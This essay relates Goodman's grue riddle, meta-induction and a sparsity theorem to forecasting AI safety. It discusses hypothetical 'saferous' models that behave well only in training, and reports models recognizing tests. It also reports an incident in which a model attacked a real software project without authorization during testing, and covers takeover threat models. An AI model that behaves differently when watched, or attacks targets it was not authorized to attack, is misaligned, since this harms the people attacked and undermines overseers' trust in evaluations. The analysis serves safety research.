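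Banning predicates that mention times and places would also rule out useful inductions. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, give the example of using a random sample to estimate how many members of a group were born in France. The ban would still allow some bad inductions. Someone could describe each of the thousand emeralds in the sample so precisely, down to its exact mass, that no other emerald fits, and then define a predicate that applies to anything that fits one of those descriptions or is blue. The predicate applies to every emerald in the sample, but to other emeralds only if they are blue.

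### Entrenchment

Goodman called a predicate projectible if its observed instances support applying it to new cases. But the term only names the difference between "green" and "grue". To explain it, he appealed to entrenchment, which a predicate gains as people use it to make predictions. People tend to drop predicates whose predictions keep failing, so a well-entrenched predicate usually has a record of success.

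Goodman used entrenchment to eliminate hypotheses. He began with those that have some observed instances, no known counterexamples, and cases still to check. If two of these conflict and one uses much better entrenched predicates, his rule eliminates the other. For example, "all emeralds are grue" conflicts with "all emeralds are green". People had projected "green" many times but had never projected "grue", so Goodman rejected the grue hypothesis. If the predicates are about equally entrenched, the rule favors neither hypothesis.

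One objection is that entrenchment may be an accident of history. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner 2020) describes W. V. Quine's reply that evolution shaped people to notice the properties that helped their ancestors survive. It was useful to recognize green things, but not grue ones. This gives some reason to trust human categories for plants and animals, but much less reason to trust them for advanced AI, which those ancestors never encountered.

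Another objection is that the rule penalizes new concepts. "Electron" had no record when physicists first used it. Goodman answered that a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from related older ones, and that his rule removes a new predicate only when it conflicts with a much better entrenched one. "Superintelligent" might inherit some entrenchment from "intelligent". But the record of "intelligent" comes mostly from describing people, and a predicate that works for people may not work for machines. So it matters where a predicate's record comes from, and whether a warranting fact, in Norton's sense, would extend that record to AI.

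### Simplicity and measurement

Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, explains why it is hard to make precise the common claim that "green" is a better predicate than "grue" because it is simpler. Anyone can define a new symbol Ξ that stands for all of a complicated theory's equations at once and write the theory as Ξ = 0, so every contrived hypothesis is short in some language.

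Scorzato's solution is to define simplicity and measurement together. A theory must list the basic quantities it assumes people can measure directly, and each measurement must give a central value with a single unbroken margin of error. The theory's complexity is the length of its shortest formulation that meets this condition. In general, Ξ doesn't meet it. Neither does "grue" close to the deadline, when an observer who is slightly unsure of the time can't tell whether a green emerald is grue.

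Scorzato proposes a general rule meant to match the choices on which scientists broadly agree, but doesn't try to show that simple theories are more likely to be true, which would mean answering Hume. Applied to AI, the rule would favor forecasts about quantities such as costs and error rates. It would be harder to apply to "safe" or "intelligent", because people first have to agree on how to define these words in terms of things they can measure.

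### Safe and saferous

Ebtekar and colleagues apply the riddle to AI safety. Let E be any condition that holds throughout a model's training but not once people are using the model. "Saferous" means safe while E holds and dangerous otherwise. Developers who train a model on safe responses are also training it on saferous ones, so its good behavior in training fits either description. This is the no-free-lunch problem applied to predicting safety.

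There is no good reason to believe most hypotheses of this type. E could be "the date is before March 3, 2027" or "fewer than ten million people have used this model". Anyone can invent endless conditions like these, about any object, and nobody could act on all of them. But some deserve to be taken seriously. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do things its developers trained it to refuse, can be seen as changing some condition that held throughout training.

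Thorn and Schurz's answer to Goodman suggests a way to tell which conditions are serious. They consider induction in an ideal case, where the sample is random and being in it makes no difference to an object's intrinsic properties, an assumption they call domain stability. A green emerald in the sample would then still have been green if nobody had examined it. But it would not have been grue, because an unexamined emerald has to be blue to be grue. Which emeralds are grue therefore depends on which ones people examine, so the proportion of grue emeralds in the sample is no guide to the proportion among the rest.

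This answer doesn't depend on which predicate is more familiar. Thorn and Schurz imagine Tamara, who can detect color only with a sensor that shows whether things are grue. She doesn't know the date. The sensor shows that all the emeralds in her sample are grue. She then learns that she examined them before the deadline and works out that they are green. She should expect other emeralds to be green, even though she can detect green only by first detecting grue. The answer assumes that examining emeralds doesn't affect their color, which only a skeptic about all induction would doubt.

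Domain stability can fail even for ordinary predicates. If examining emeralds turned them green, we could infer nothing about those still in the ground from finding a thousand green ones. In a safety test, domain stability requires that the model would have behaved the same way if nobody had been testing it. Evidence that the model can detect E and that E affects its behavior would count against domain stability and make a saferous hypothesis worth taking seriously, but nobody has such evidence about March 3, 2027.

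Roberts gives a good example of how specific evidence can defeat an inference. If most Swedes are socialists and Petersen is a Swede, then Petersen is probably a socialist, unless we also know that he belongs to the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society. Roberts doesn't require us to know that Petersen was picked at random, which makes this standard less strict than Thorn and Schurz's ideal conditions. The mere possibility that a model is saferous doesn't defeat an inference about it, just as the mere possibility that Petersen is unusual doesn't defeat the inference about him.

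### Evidence that models recognize tests

There is now specific evidence for one condition, "the model takes itself to be in a test". OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes increased signs that the model knew when someone was evaluating it. Mowshowitz quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026). The safety lab Apollo Research had already concluded that, because the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more aware of tests, its low rates of misbehavior "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as Transformer quoted in September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

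Apollo's words "or misalignment" are important. If a model recognizes a test, its good behavior on it is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere, but this doesn't show that it will behave badly. It might have acted the same way without recognizing the test. To find out, researchers have to change what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behavior changes.

In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing its hacking ability, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project without authorization. AISI wrote in its technical paper, which Willison quotes, that it was uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. AISI later replayed the scenario and reported the results in October in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated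 person did not lower the rate of attacks. So a belief that the target was fictional probably doesn't explain the attack, unless the model disbelieved what the researchers told it.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become safer, better at spotting tests, or both.

### Three predicates compared

The description "scores 90% on this test" projects well if the conditions stay the same. A model that retakes the test will probably get a similar score, because neither the model nor the questions have changed. The prediction is less reliable if the questions change even slightly.

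*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and the questions in each family require the same skill but differ in their details. Each model was asked each question six times. The paper uses the results to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes sixteen correct answers.

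| Model | Correct on a single try | All sixteen answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. These figures don't apply to easy questions in general, because the test included only questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

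A model's answer to a question is a good guide to its next answer to the same question. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread at random over all its tries, it would have got sixteen answers right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because it tended to fail the same questions each time. But a failure on one question was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others in the family, even though they look nearly the same to people. Gemini 4 Carbon answered a typical question correctly four times in a row 93.8% of the time. For four unrelated questions, that would give a success rate of 77.4%. The actual rate for four questions from the same family was only slightly higher, at 80.5%.

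"Generally intelligent" is harder to project than a test score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that language models can beat the average person on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go with a wider set of abilities, but that is at best a fact about one species. They define a system as generally intelligent to the extent that it can use information to reach many different goals in many different settings. There is no neutral way to weigh these goals and settings against each other, so one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while an equally plausible one gives it a very different number.

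Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar in humans. If they are right, an absurd mistake doesn't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence, and an outstanding result in one field doesn't show that it is competent in others.

*Humanity's First Exam* supports this view. The types of question that people found harder tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects was among the easiest for people and the hardest for models. The comparison is rough, because people answered a larger set of draft questions than the models did, and the researchers wrote all the questions to make models fail. Still, anyone who assumed that what is easy for people is easy for AI would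 have predicted these results badly.

"Generally intelligent" could still prove useful for making predictions about machines. Forecasters would have grounds for using the term if models that did better on one set of tests also did better at unrelated work. But they would have to check this in machines instead of relying on what is true of people.

AI models have a long record of behaving safely in ordinary conversations, and their training gives a reason to expect this, because developers train them to behave well. But the description "behaves safely" failed to project in the July incident. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 instances of unauthorized action on the live internet. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it had not been clear that models with this training needed explicit instructions against social engineering (manipulating people). The testers had in effect projected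 good behavior from ordinary situations to a hacking challenge with no apparent solution.

Anthropic claims more narrowly that such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to conduct a cyberattack. This claim contains a condition, as "saferous" does, but the condition isn't arbitrary, because an instruction to attack computer systems could easily affect whether a model attacks them. The narrower predicate is better supported than "behaves safely", but it doesn't cover a model that someone instructs to attack.

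### Features that people don't recognize

The predicates that best predict what AI will do may not be ones people already use. Buckner discusses adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network. In one case, researchers changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and a network labeled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues found evidence that such errors come from features that people can't recognize but that carry real information about what is in the pictures. Many researchers had thought the errors came from networks picking up meaningless noise in their training data. Networks that the team trained only on adversarial images classified ordinary new photographs well. When the team removed the unrecognizable features from the training images, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary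 photographs.

Buckner suggests that some sciences may come to depend on features like these. Quine's argument doesn't rule out projecting other predicates, because it shows at most that it is reasonable to start with the similarities people notice. But Buckner also warns that some of the features may be artifacts of the networks. A lens flare in a photograph reliably indicates a bright light, but the camera produces it, and a different camera might not. If people can't tell what a feature is, they also don't know when it will stop being useful.

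Even if a rejecter is right that familiar human categories are a poor guide to AI, other categories may be a good one. *Humanity's First Exam* contains a possible example. In one family of four questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. That question was failed in 78 of 108 tries, while the other three had 11 failures in total. People had checked that all four questions followed the same logic. The models came from three companies, so they were probably all responding to some feature of that question that the checkers hadn't noticed. "Spatial reasoning" doesn't pick out this feature, but the feature projects from one model to another.

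### Naming the predicates that fail

"Advanced AI will be unlike anything before it" is as vague as "the future will resemble the past". Advanced AI will resemble earlier technologies in countless respects, such as using energy and costing money, and will differ from them in countless others. A person who says that AI is different has to say which predicates won't project from earlier technologies to it. They might say that "people stay in control of it" won't, because earlier technologies couldn't make plans and advanced AI will be able to. People can look for evidence about this claim, but it depends on projecting another predicate, "makes plans", from present systems to future ones.

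A person who rejects every predicate can't make that argument. They also can't project "more capable", "faster" or "harder to control", which people learned to apply by observing people, animals and machines. They can still say that AI will be more capable than any human, because the words keep their meaning. But they have no evidence that this will be true of any future machine, or that a machine that was more capable would do the other things people associate with capability, such as finding ways around obstacles.

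The rejecter could reply that they are projecting only one pattern, in which technologies leave people in control until advanced AI arrives but not afterward. This is a saferous hypothesis about technology as a whole, where E is the condition that advanced AI doesn't yet exist. It may be true, but like any saferous hypothesis, it is gratuitous without evidence that E makes a difference.

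## When a difference between past and future cases does no harm

The record so far fits both the hypothesis that people stay in control of every technology and the hypothesis that they do so until advanced AI arrives. The first is simpler because the second adds a condition. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) proves a theorem relevant to choosing between such hypotheses. It gives a condition under which a rule learned from one set of cases will hold in other cases, even if those look very different.

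Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, sees the question as central to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He argues in *Theory and AI Alignment* that any model a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it wants only to be helpful. Whether it will act that way after release is an open question, and he doubts that anyone can begin to answer it without theorems about cases unlike those in training.

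### Features and sparse hypotheses

In the theorem, each case is a list of *n* features, such as the colors of a photograph's pixels or a person's age, occupation and hours of work in a census. A hypothesis gives a yes-or-no answer for every possible case, such as whether the photograph shows a cat. It is sparse if the answer depends on only a few features, at most *k*. The training distribution is how often each combination of features occurs among the cases a learner learns from, and the test distribution is how often each occurs among the cases it then has to predict.

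Classic results in learning theory guarantee good predictions when training and test cases come from the same distribution. Aaronson and colleagues show that the two distributions need to match only on certain features. Suppose the true rule and the learner's hypothesis each depend on at most *k* features, and the hypothesis is right about every training case. With enough training cases, the hypothesis will very probably be right about nearly all test cases too, as long as the features that either it or the true rule depends on have the same joint distribution in both. All other features can change in any way. For example, if every training photograph had a red pixel in one corner and no new photograph does, a cat classifier that ignores the pixel will do as well as before, provided that the pixel doesn't affect whether a photograph counts as showing a cat.

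With enough training cases, a hypothesis that fits them all will rarely disagree with the true rule on further cases from the same distribution. Whether the two disagree about a case depends only on the features they use, so disagreements stay just as rare if those features keep the same distribution, even when other features change.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of training cases the learner needs is of order

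(*d* + *k* log *n*)/ε

Here ε is the share of test cases the learner may get wrong. The VC dimension, *d*, measures how flexible the rules are for a given choice of features. It is the size of the largest set of cases that rules of that type can label in every possible way.

The term *k* log *n* comes from not knowing in advance which features matter. There are at most *nᵏ* ways to choose *k* features out of *n*, and the logarithm of *nᵏ* is *k* log *n*. If *k* is 5, raising *n* from a thousand to a million only doubles this term, from about 35 to about 69. At most 2*k* features, or ten in this example, must keep the same distribution. So listing hundreds of differences between AI and electricity does little to weaken a prediction unless one of them is among the few features that matter.

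### Time and emeraldness

Aaronson and colleagues apply this idea to Goodman's riddle about green and grue, with time and emeraldness as the features. "Emeralds are green" predicts color from emeraldness alone, while "emeralds are grue" also uses time, so the green hypothesis is sparser. If the green hypothesis is true, time is irrelevant, and it does no harm that all the sampled emeralds come from before the deadline and all the others from after it.

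Someone who adopts the grue hypothesis has no such guarantee, because that hypothesis makes time a relevant feature, and no future dates occurred in training. But the guarantee also disappears if emeralds really are grue, whichever hypothesis one adopts. The theorem shows that preferring sparse rules works well if the world follows such rules, but it doesn't show that our world does.

The answer also depends on the features one starts with, since the grue hypothesis would be the sparser one for Goodman's imagined speakers of "grue" and "bleen". Aaronson and colleagues assume that experience comes already divided into features, such as what people see and what they hear. They also prove a version in which the rule can depend on a few weighted sums of features instead of a few individual features. This makes the initial list of features matter less, but for the family of rules they study, their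 bound on the number of cases then grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, *n*, instead of log *n*. Going from a thousand features to a million can therefore multiply the bound by almost a thousand.

### Predicting incomes in Texas

In an appendix, the three researchers looked for the effect of sparsity in real data. They used 2024 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, training models on Californians and testing them on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, only 287 of them from the standard set of features for this task. They used logistic regression, which gives each person a weighted score, and added a penalty that pushes weights to zero, so a heavier penalty produced a model that used fewer columns.

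| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on new Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Adding columns beyond about a hundred made almost no difference to accuracy in California but lowered it in Texas, eventually by more than nine points. At around that number, the models also started using columns whose values differed more between the two states. The sparsest models, with eight columns, did worse in both states than those with a hundred.

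Aaronson and colleagues describe this result as an association between sparsity and accuracy in a new place. They compared the states one column at a time, but the theorem concerns combinations of features, and nobody knows which features the true rule for incomes depends on. The test was also small, covering only one pair of states.

### A feature that never varied

The theorem requires past and future cases to match on the features in the hypothesis as well as those in the true rule. For example, suppose each case has two features, *x₁* and *x₂*, which can be 0 or 1, and the true answer is always *x₁*. A learner adopts the rule "*x₁* XOR *x₂*", which gives 1 if exactly one feature is 1.

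| *x₁* | *x₂* | True answer | *x₁* XOR *x₂* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If *x₂* was 0 in every training case, the learner has seen only the top two rows, where the rules agree. If *x₂* is then 1 in every test case, the learner gets every answer wrong, even if the distribution of *x₁* hasn't changed. More training cases would only repeat the top two rows. The learner can also make the opposite mistake, using *x₁* alone when XOR is the true rule. A preference for sparse rules prevents the first mistake but causes the second.

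Epidemiologists face the same problem. Rose (1985), in *Sick individuals and sick populations*, pointed out that if a whole population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of a disease, studies within that population will not detect it. They will find only what makes some people more susceptible than others. *Public Health Classics*, a commentary on Rose's paper, gives the example of a population in which everyone smokes the same amount. Researchers who studied only that population would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer.

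In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the program generally ignored it and ran to the end. Going right and going to the coin had always earned the same reward, and the program had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

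Aaronson and colleagues have another theorem that covers partial overlap like this. Roughly, if every combination of the relevant features that is reasonably common in testing is at least *r* times as common in training, the learner needs about 1/*r* times as many cases as it would if nothing had changed. With 2% of training levels like the test levels, *r* is at least 0.02, so a learner that met the theorem's other conditions would need at most about fifty times as many cases. If a relevant feature never had its new value in training, *r* is zero, and no number of cases is enough for a guarantee.

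A learner can still succeed without a guarantee. In a replication for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level, and the program learned to collect coins placed anywhere. That small variation was enough to distinguish going to the coin from going to the end of the level. But Langosco and colleagues found that a program in a maze game kept relying on location until they varied its target's position over quite a large area.

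### Capability as the constant feature

Aaronson and colleagues' theorem suggests a more precise version of the claim that nothing as capable as advanced AI has ever existed, though they don't apply it to historical precedents. Let *x₁* be 1 if a technology's makers can monitor and correct it, and let *x₂* be 1 if the technology is more capable than people. An optimist might hold that people stay in control whenever *x₁* is 1, and a pessimist that they stay in control only if *x₁* is 1 and *x₂* is 0. Since *x₂* was 0 for every earlier technology, the historical record can't support one rule over the other.

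This version of "AI is different" includes a named feature and a reason why history might not reveal its effects. But it is relevant only to predictions about outcomes that depend on capability. A data center's electricity use depends on its hardware and how heavily people use it, and a more capable program on the same hardware need not use more electricity. How fast hospitals adopt AI may likewise depend mainly on regulation and how long it takes to retrain staff.

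The optimist can also reply that capability has varied within the record, especially among AI systems. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* argues that experience with AI so far does not suggest a single threshold past which all is lost. In the comments, one participant imagines successive models taking on more responsibility, like a worker who rises from intern to manager, then to mayor of a town, then to head of a province. If models tended to pursue their own goals in secret, people would see larger and larger failures along the way and could learn which safety methods keep working as models improve.

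Aaronson expected something similar in an interview with Filan (2023). Someone had asked a GPT model to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, and the model named the telltale condition "not five". Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's attempt at deceit and expected models to get better at it gradually, while people could watch. But Aaronson conceded that if AI jumped abruptly from harmless to secretly plotting, the problem would seem impossible. The July 2026 incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project supports the expectation that serious failures will appear before catastrophic ones. It doesn't show that people will notice every dangerous tendency in time, particularly as models get better at recognizing tests.

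Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, focus on a narrower feature, whether an AI has a realistic option of killing everyone. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the book's website, they imagine testing whether a co-worker named Bob would make a good dictator by first making him mock dictator of a town. Bob might behave well while the townspeople can still beat him up, but differently once he commands an army. Similarly, an AI that people can safely test either sees no real chance of taking over or is dumb enough to be fooled by a fake chance. On this view, general capability can rise through many intermediate levels while *x₂* stays at 0. In *Will there be warning shots?*, they add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

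A commenter on *A non-review* accepts that the two situations differ but suggests they may be similar "in the relevant respects", as when a machine built in America works in Australia. This is close to the theorem's condition, but it leaves open whether a real chance of taking over is a relevant respect. Experiments could provide some evidence by varying smaller opportunities, such as the chance to cheat on a task unnoticed. If models behaved worse as their chances improved, that would support the pessimist. If they didn't, the result would be reassuring, just as coins in the rightmost 20% were informative about coins elsewhere. But Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that extending the result to a superintelligence relies on an untested theory of how minds change as they get smarter. They point out that Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions in a thousand areas and still fails near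 the speed of light.

The example of Bob depends on a record in which the relevant feature has varied, because some people have gained great power and others haven't. Anyone who accepts that record has some evidence that power changes behavior. Someone who rejects every precedent can't use the record, so they have no evidence that *x₂* makes a difference. The theorem doesn't help them either, because the pessimist's rule depends on *x₂* and has no more of a guarantee than the optimist's once *x₂* changes.

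### What the theorem presupposes

The theorem takes the list of features as given, but the two sides disagree about what belongs on it. Among the systems people have tested, capability has varied a great deal, although never up to the level of a superintelligence, while the feature "could take over" has never varied at all. Both descriptions fit every tested system, and we can't determine from the mathematics which feature the outcome depends on.

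The historical record is also small. If *k* is 5, *n* is a thousand and ε is 10%, then *k* log *n* divided by ε is about 345, before allowing for *d* and the other factors. Twenty earlier technologies fall far short of that. The theorem also requires independent draws from one distribution, which these technologies are not, since each depended on those before it. AI developers can run thousands of tests, so they could come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions for predictions about similar models.

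Finally, the theorem assumes that the truth is sparse, but lasting unemployment might depend on dozens of features of an economy, with no simple rule that covers past and future cases. Aaronson and colleagues have a version for cases where no sparse rule fits exactly. It limits the learner's error on test cases to at most (opt + λ)/*r* + ε, where opt is the lowest training error that any sparse rule achieves, and λ is the lowest sum of training and test error for any single sparse rule. If opt is 2%, λ is 5% and *r* is a half, the bound is 14% plus ε. But λ includes errors on the test cases, so a forecaster can't calculate it from past cases alone.

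## Whether induction can be defended as the best available bet

Aaronson and colleagues' theorems guarantee good predictions only if past and future cases match in ways that nobody can fully check beforehand. In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended induction without assuming such a match. He agreed with Hume that nobody can show that induction will work, but argued that people still have a reason to use it if it works whenever any method does. Henderson repeats Reichenbach's comparison with a physician who doesn't know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else will. Philosophers call this defense a vindication because it gives a reason to use induction without showing that its conclusions are likely to be true.

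### The straight rule

Reichenbach thought that the aim of induction was to find limiting frequencies. A limiting frequency is the value that the proportion of cases with some outcome approaches as a series continues without end, such as the proportion of heads in endless coin tosses. His method, the straight rule, is to assume that the limiting frequency equals the frequency so far. After 8 successes in 10 cases, the estimate is 0.8. He called such an estimate a posit, a kind of bet that people act on as if it were true.

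The straight rule estimates that the limiting frequency of a series equals the frequency observed so far. If the series has a limit, these estimates converge to it by the definition of a limit. Suppose the limiting frequency is 0.7. Then for any margin, however small, the observed frequency eventually stays within that margin of 0.7, and so does the estimate. If the series has no limit, no method can find one.

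| | The frequency has a limit | The frequency has no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight rule | Finds the limit eventually | Fails |
| Any other method | May or may not find the limit | Fails |

The straight rule does at least as well as any other method whether or not limiting frequencies exist, so someone who wants to find them loses nothing by using it.

This argument is a reason to give precedents some weight. Under the weighted rule of succession, any weight above zero brings the estimate toward the observed frequency as cases accumulate. With a weight of zero, the estimate is right in the long run only if the limit happens to be 50%. But the argument can't show whether the weight should be 1 or 0.001, since the estimate converges to the same limit with either.

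### What convergence leaves open

Infinitely many other rules also converge to the limit. One is "the observed frequency minus 5/*n*", where *n* is the number of cases. After 8 successes in 10 cases, it gives 0.3, while the straight rule gives 0.8. After 800 successes in 1,000 cases, it gives 0.795, and the difference keeps shrinking toward zero. Another such rule makes arbitrary predictions for the first million cases and uses the observed frequency afterward.

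Reichenbach knew about these rivals and replied that the straight rule is easier to use and carries the smallest risk. But ease of use is no reason to expect better predictions, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that the risk is smallest without assuming that early frequencies are usually close to the limit.

The argument therefore guarantees nothing about the short run, which is when people make predictions, as Laurence BonJour and Wesley Salmon objected. Someone with a record of twenty earlier technologies can't wait for the frequency to settle. Human extinction caused by advanced AI would be a single event, so it has no limiting frequency, and there are no earlier cases to which the straight rule could be applied.

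Reichenbach also compared someone who uses induction to a man who wants to fish in an unexplored part of the sea. He said the man should cast his net, since he will certainly catch nothing if he doesn't try. Marc Lange pointed out that this assumes the man has nothing to lose by trying. A government that relies on a reassuring forecast about AI could lose a great deal if the forecast is wrong, so it might do better to prepare for several outcomes than to bet on one.

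The lower right cell of the table also contains a mistake, because a series can have no limiting frequency and still be predictable. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, considers this the most destructive objection and traces it to a 1936 paper by Herz. For example, a series might have one success, then two failures, four successes, eight failures, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. The share of successes never settles and keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds, but anyone who notices the doubling can predict every case.

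Reichenbach answered that if some other method predicts such a series well, it succeeds often, so induction will lead people to trust it. This is a good idea, but it applies induction to methods as well as to events, and Reichenbach never worked out how these two uses are related.

### Betting on methods

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz developed this idea into what he calls meta-induction, which bases predictions on the past success of different methods. Before each event, every method in a pool gives a prediction between 0 and 1. The forecaster sees these predictions and makes one of their own. Each prediction then receives a loss between 0 and 1, depending on how far it was from the outcome.

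A forecaster who always copies the method with the best record so far can fail badly. Suppose one method always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of what the forecaster predicts. The forecaster is then wrong every time, while at least one of the methods is right at least half the time. Schurz's forecaster avoids this by predicting a weighted average of the methods' predictions, with more weight on methods that have smaller past losses. In one standard version, a method's weight shrinks exponentially as its losses grow. When this version is tuned for twenty rounds and two methods, total losses of 2 and 5 so far give weights of about 83% and 17%.

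The forecaster's regret is their total loss minus the total loss of the method that turns out to have done best. Ortner (2022), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Meta-Induction*, gives the standard bound for this type of forecaster. With *m* methods and *n* rounds, the average regret per round is at most

√(ln *m* / 2*n*)

This requires a loss function, such as the distance between prediction and outcome, for which the loss of the average prediction is never greater than the average loss of the individual predictions. The forecaster must also know the number of rounds in advance to tune the weights, though similar bounds exist for forecasters who don't. The table gives the bound for ten methods.

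| Rounds | Most the forecaster can lose per round beyond the best method |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

Nobody can lose more than 1 in a round, so the bound for a single round rules nothing out. But the bounds hold for every possible series of events, so they don't assume that the future will resemble the past. They are consistent with the no-free-lunch results because they only compare the forecaster with the methods in the pool. If all ten methods do no better than chance, the forecaster may do no better either.

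Schurz uses this result to defend ordinary induction. Mathematics shows that it is reasonable to weight methods by their success, and experience shows that inductive methods have so far succeeded more than rivals such as clairvoyance, so it is reasonable to favor inductive methods. Schurz argues that this isn't circular, because the mathematical step doesn't rely on experience.

Sterkenburg thinks the argument achieves a lot but proves less than it seems to. Being the best method so far isn't enough to justify simply adopting science's predictions. If science has a weight of 83% and predicts 0.9, while astrology has a weight of 17% and predicts 0.1, the forecaster should predict about 0.76, not 0.9. Science has to be so far ahead of the other methods that it has nearly all the weight. Even then, the argument supports following science only for now, since the weights would change if it began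 to fail.

In a follow-up paper subtitled *The Pool of Strategies*, Sterkenburg says the argument must also work for a pool that grows as people invent new methods. The bound above is for a fixed pool. Schurz has a long-run result for growing pools, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially. Growing pools matter for AI, where people keep inventing new ways to forecast.

### Accessible methods

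Schurz's forecaster competes only with methods whose predictions they can see. Ebtekar and colleagues extend the idea to every method they call accessible, meaning that a short program could describe it given the information the forecaster already has. The text of *Hamlet*, for example, is long, but a short instruction can retrieve it for someone who owns a copy or can download it. Next year's sports results are not accessible to anyone, because no short instruction will retrieve them.

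Ebtekar and colleagues start from Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 and which Rathmanner and Hutter's *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends as a gold standard. It treats every possible computer program as a method and initially gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. Ebtekar and colleagues let the programs look things up in the forecaster's information, so a program can be short even if it uses a large library of software or historical records.

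They measure loss in bits. A forecaster who gives a probability of 1/2 to what happens loses one bit, one who gives it 1/4 loses two, and so on. A forecaster who averages methods in this way loses at most log₂(1/*w*) bits more in total than any one of them, where *w* is that method's starting weight. For a method with a starting weight of 1/1,024, the limit is ten bits, no matter how long the series lasts.

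Their Theorem 3 shows what a rival needs in order to do better than this ideal forecaster. In simplified form, it is

regret ≤ K(*x* | *q*) − K(*x* | *p*, *q*) + *c*

Here *x* is the data to predict, *q* is the forecaster's information, and *p* is the rival's program. K(*x* | *q*) is roughly the number of bits needed to describe the data using *q*. The difference between the two K terms is therefore the amount of information about the data that the rival's program already contained and the forecaster lacked. The constant *c* depends only on which computer the theory uses as its reference.

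For example, a program that contains next season's football results will beat the forecaster by a wide margin, but one that contains a million random digits unrelated to football will not, even if it is just as long. Another of their theorems shows that a short program can't be expected to generate much information about the data beyond what the forecaster already has, so nobody can reliably invent a much better rival from the same information.

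Giving the ideal forecaster extra information can increase its total loss by at most a constant, because one short program ignores the information. Access to historical precedents therefore adds little to the forecaster's loss if they turn out to be useless for predicting AI, while useful precedents can reduce its loss by a growing amount for as long as the series lasts. People with limited time can't try every program, so they might still do better to ignore a large body of doubtful evidence.

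### Objections to the gold standard

Ebtekar and colleagues cite several critics of Solomonoff induction. One of them, Neth (2022), points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the length of a program depends on the programming language. In an ordinary language, the shortest program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. But someone could design a language in which the second program is shorter, as with "grue" and "green". After seeing ten zeros, forecasters who use different languages may make opposite predictions.

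Defenders reply that forecasters with different languages will come to agree as they see more data. They also answer the objection that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction by saying that computers can approximate it. Neth shows that these two replies don't work together, because different approximations don't always come to agree.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why approximating the ideal loses what made it attractive. In an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, for any prediction program that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a series of zeros and ones in which each digit is the one the program rates less likely. The program never gives the correct next digit more than a 50% chance, so no usable program can learn every pattern that a computer can produce. Sterkenburg adds that any usable method counts as an approximation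 of Solomonoff induction for some choice of language, so the advice to approximate it gives almost no guidance. He recommends thinking hard about which inductive bias a method has and where that bias is appropriate.

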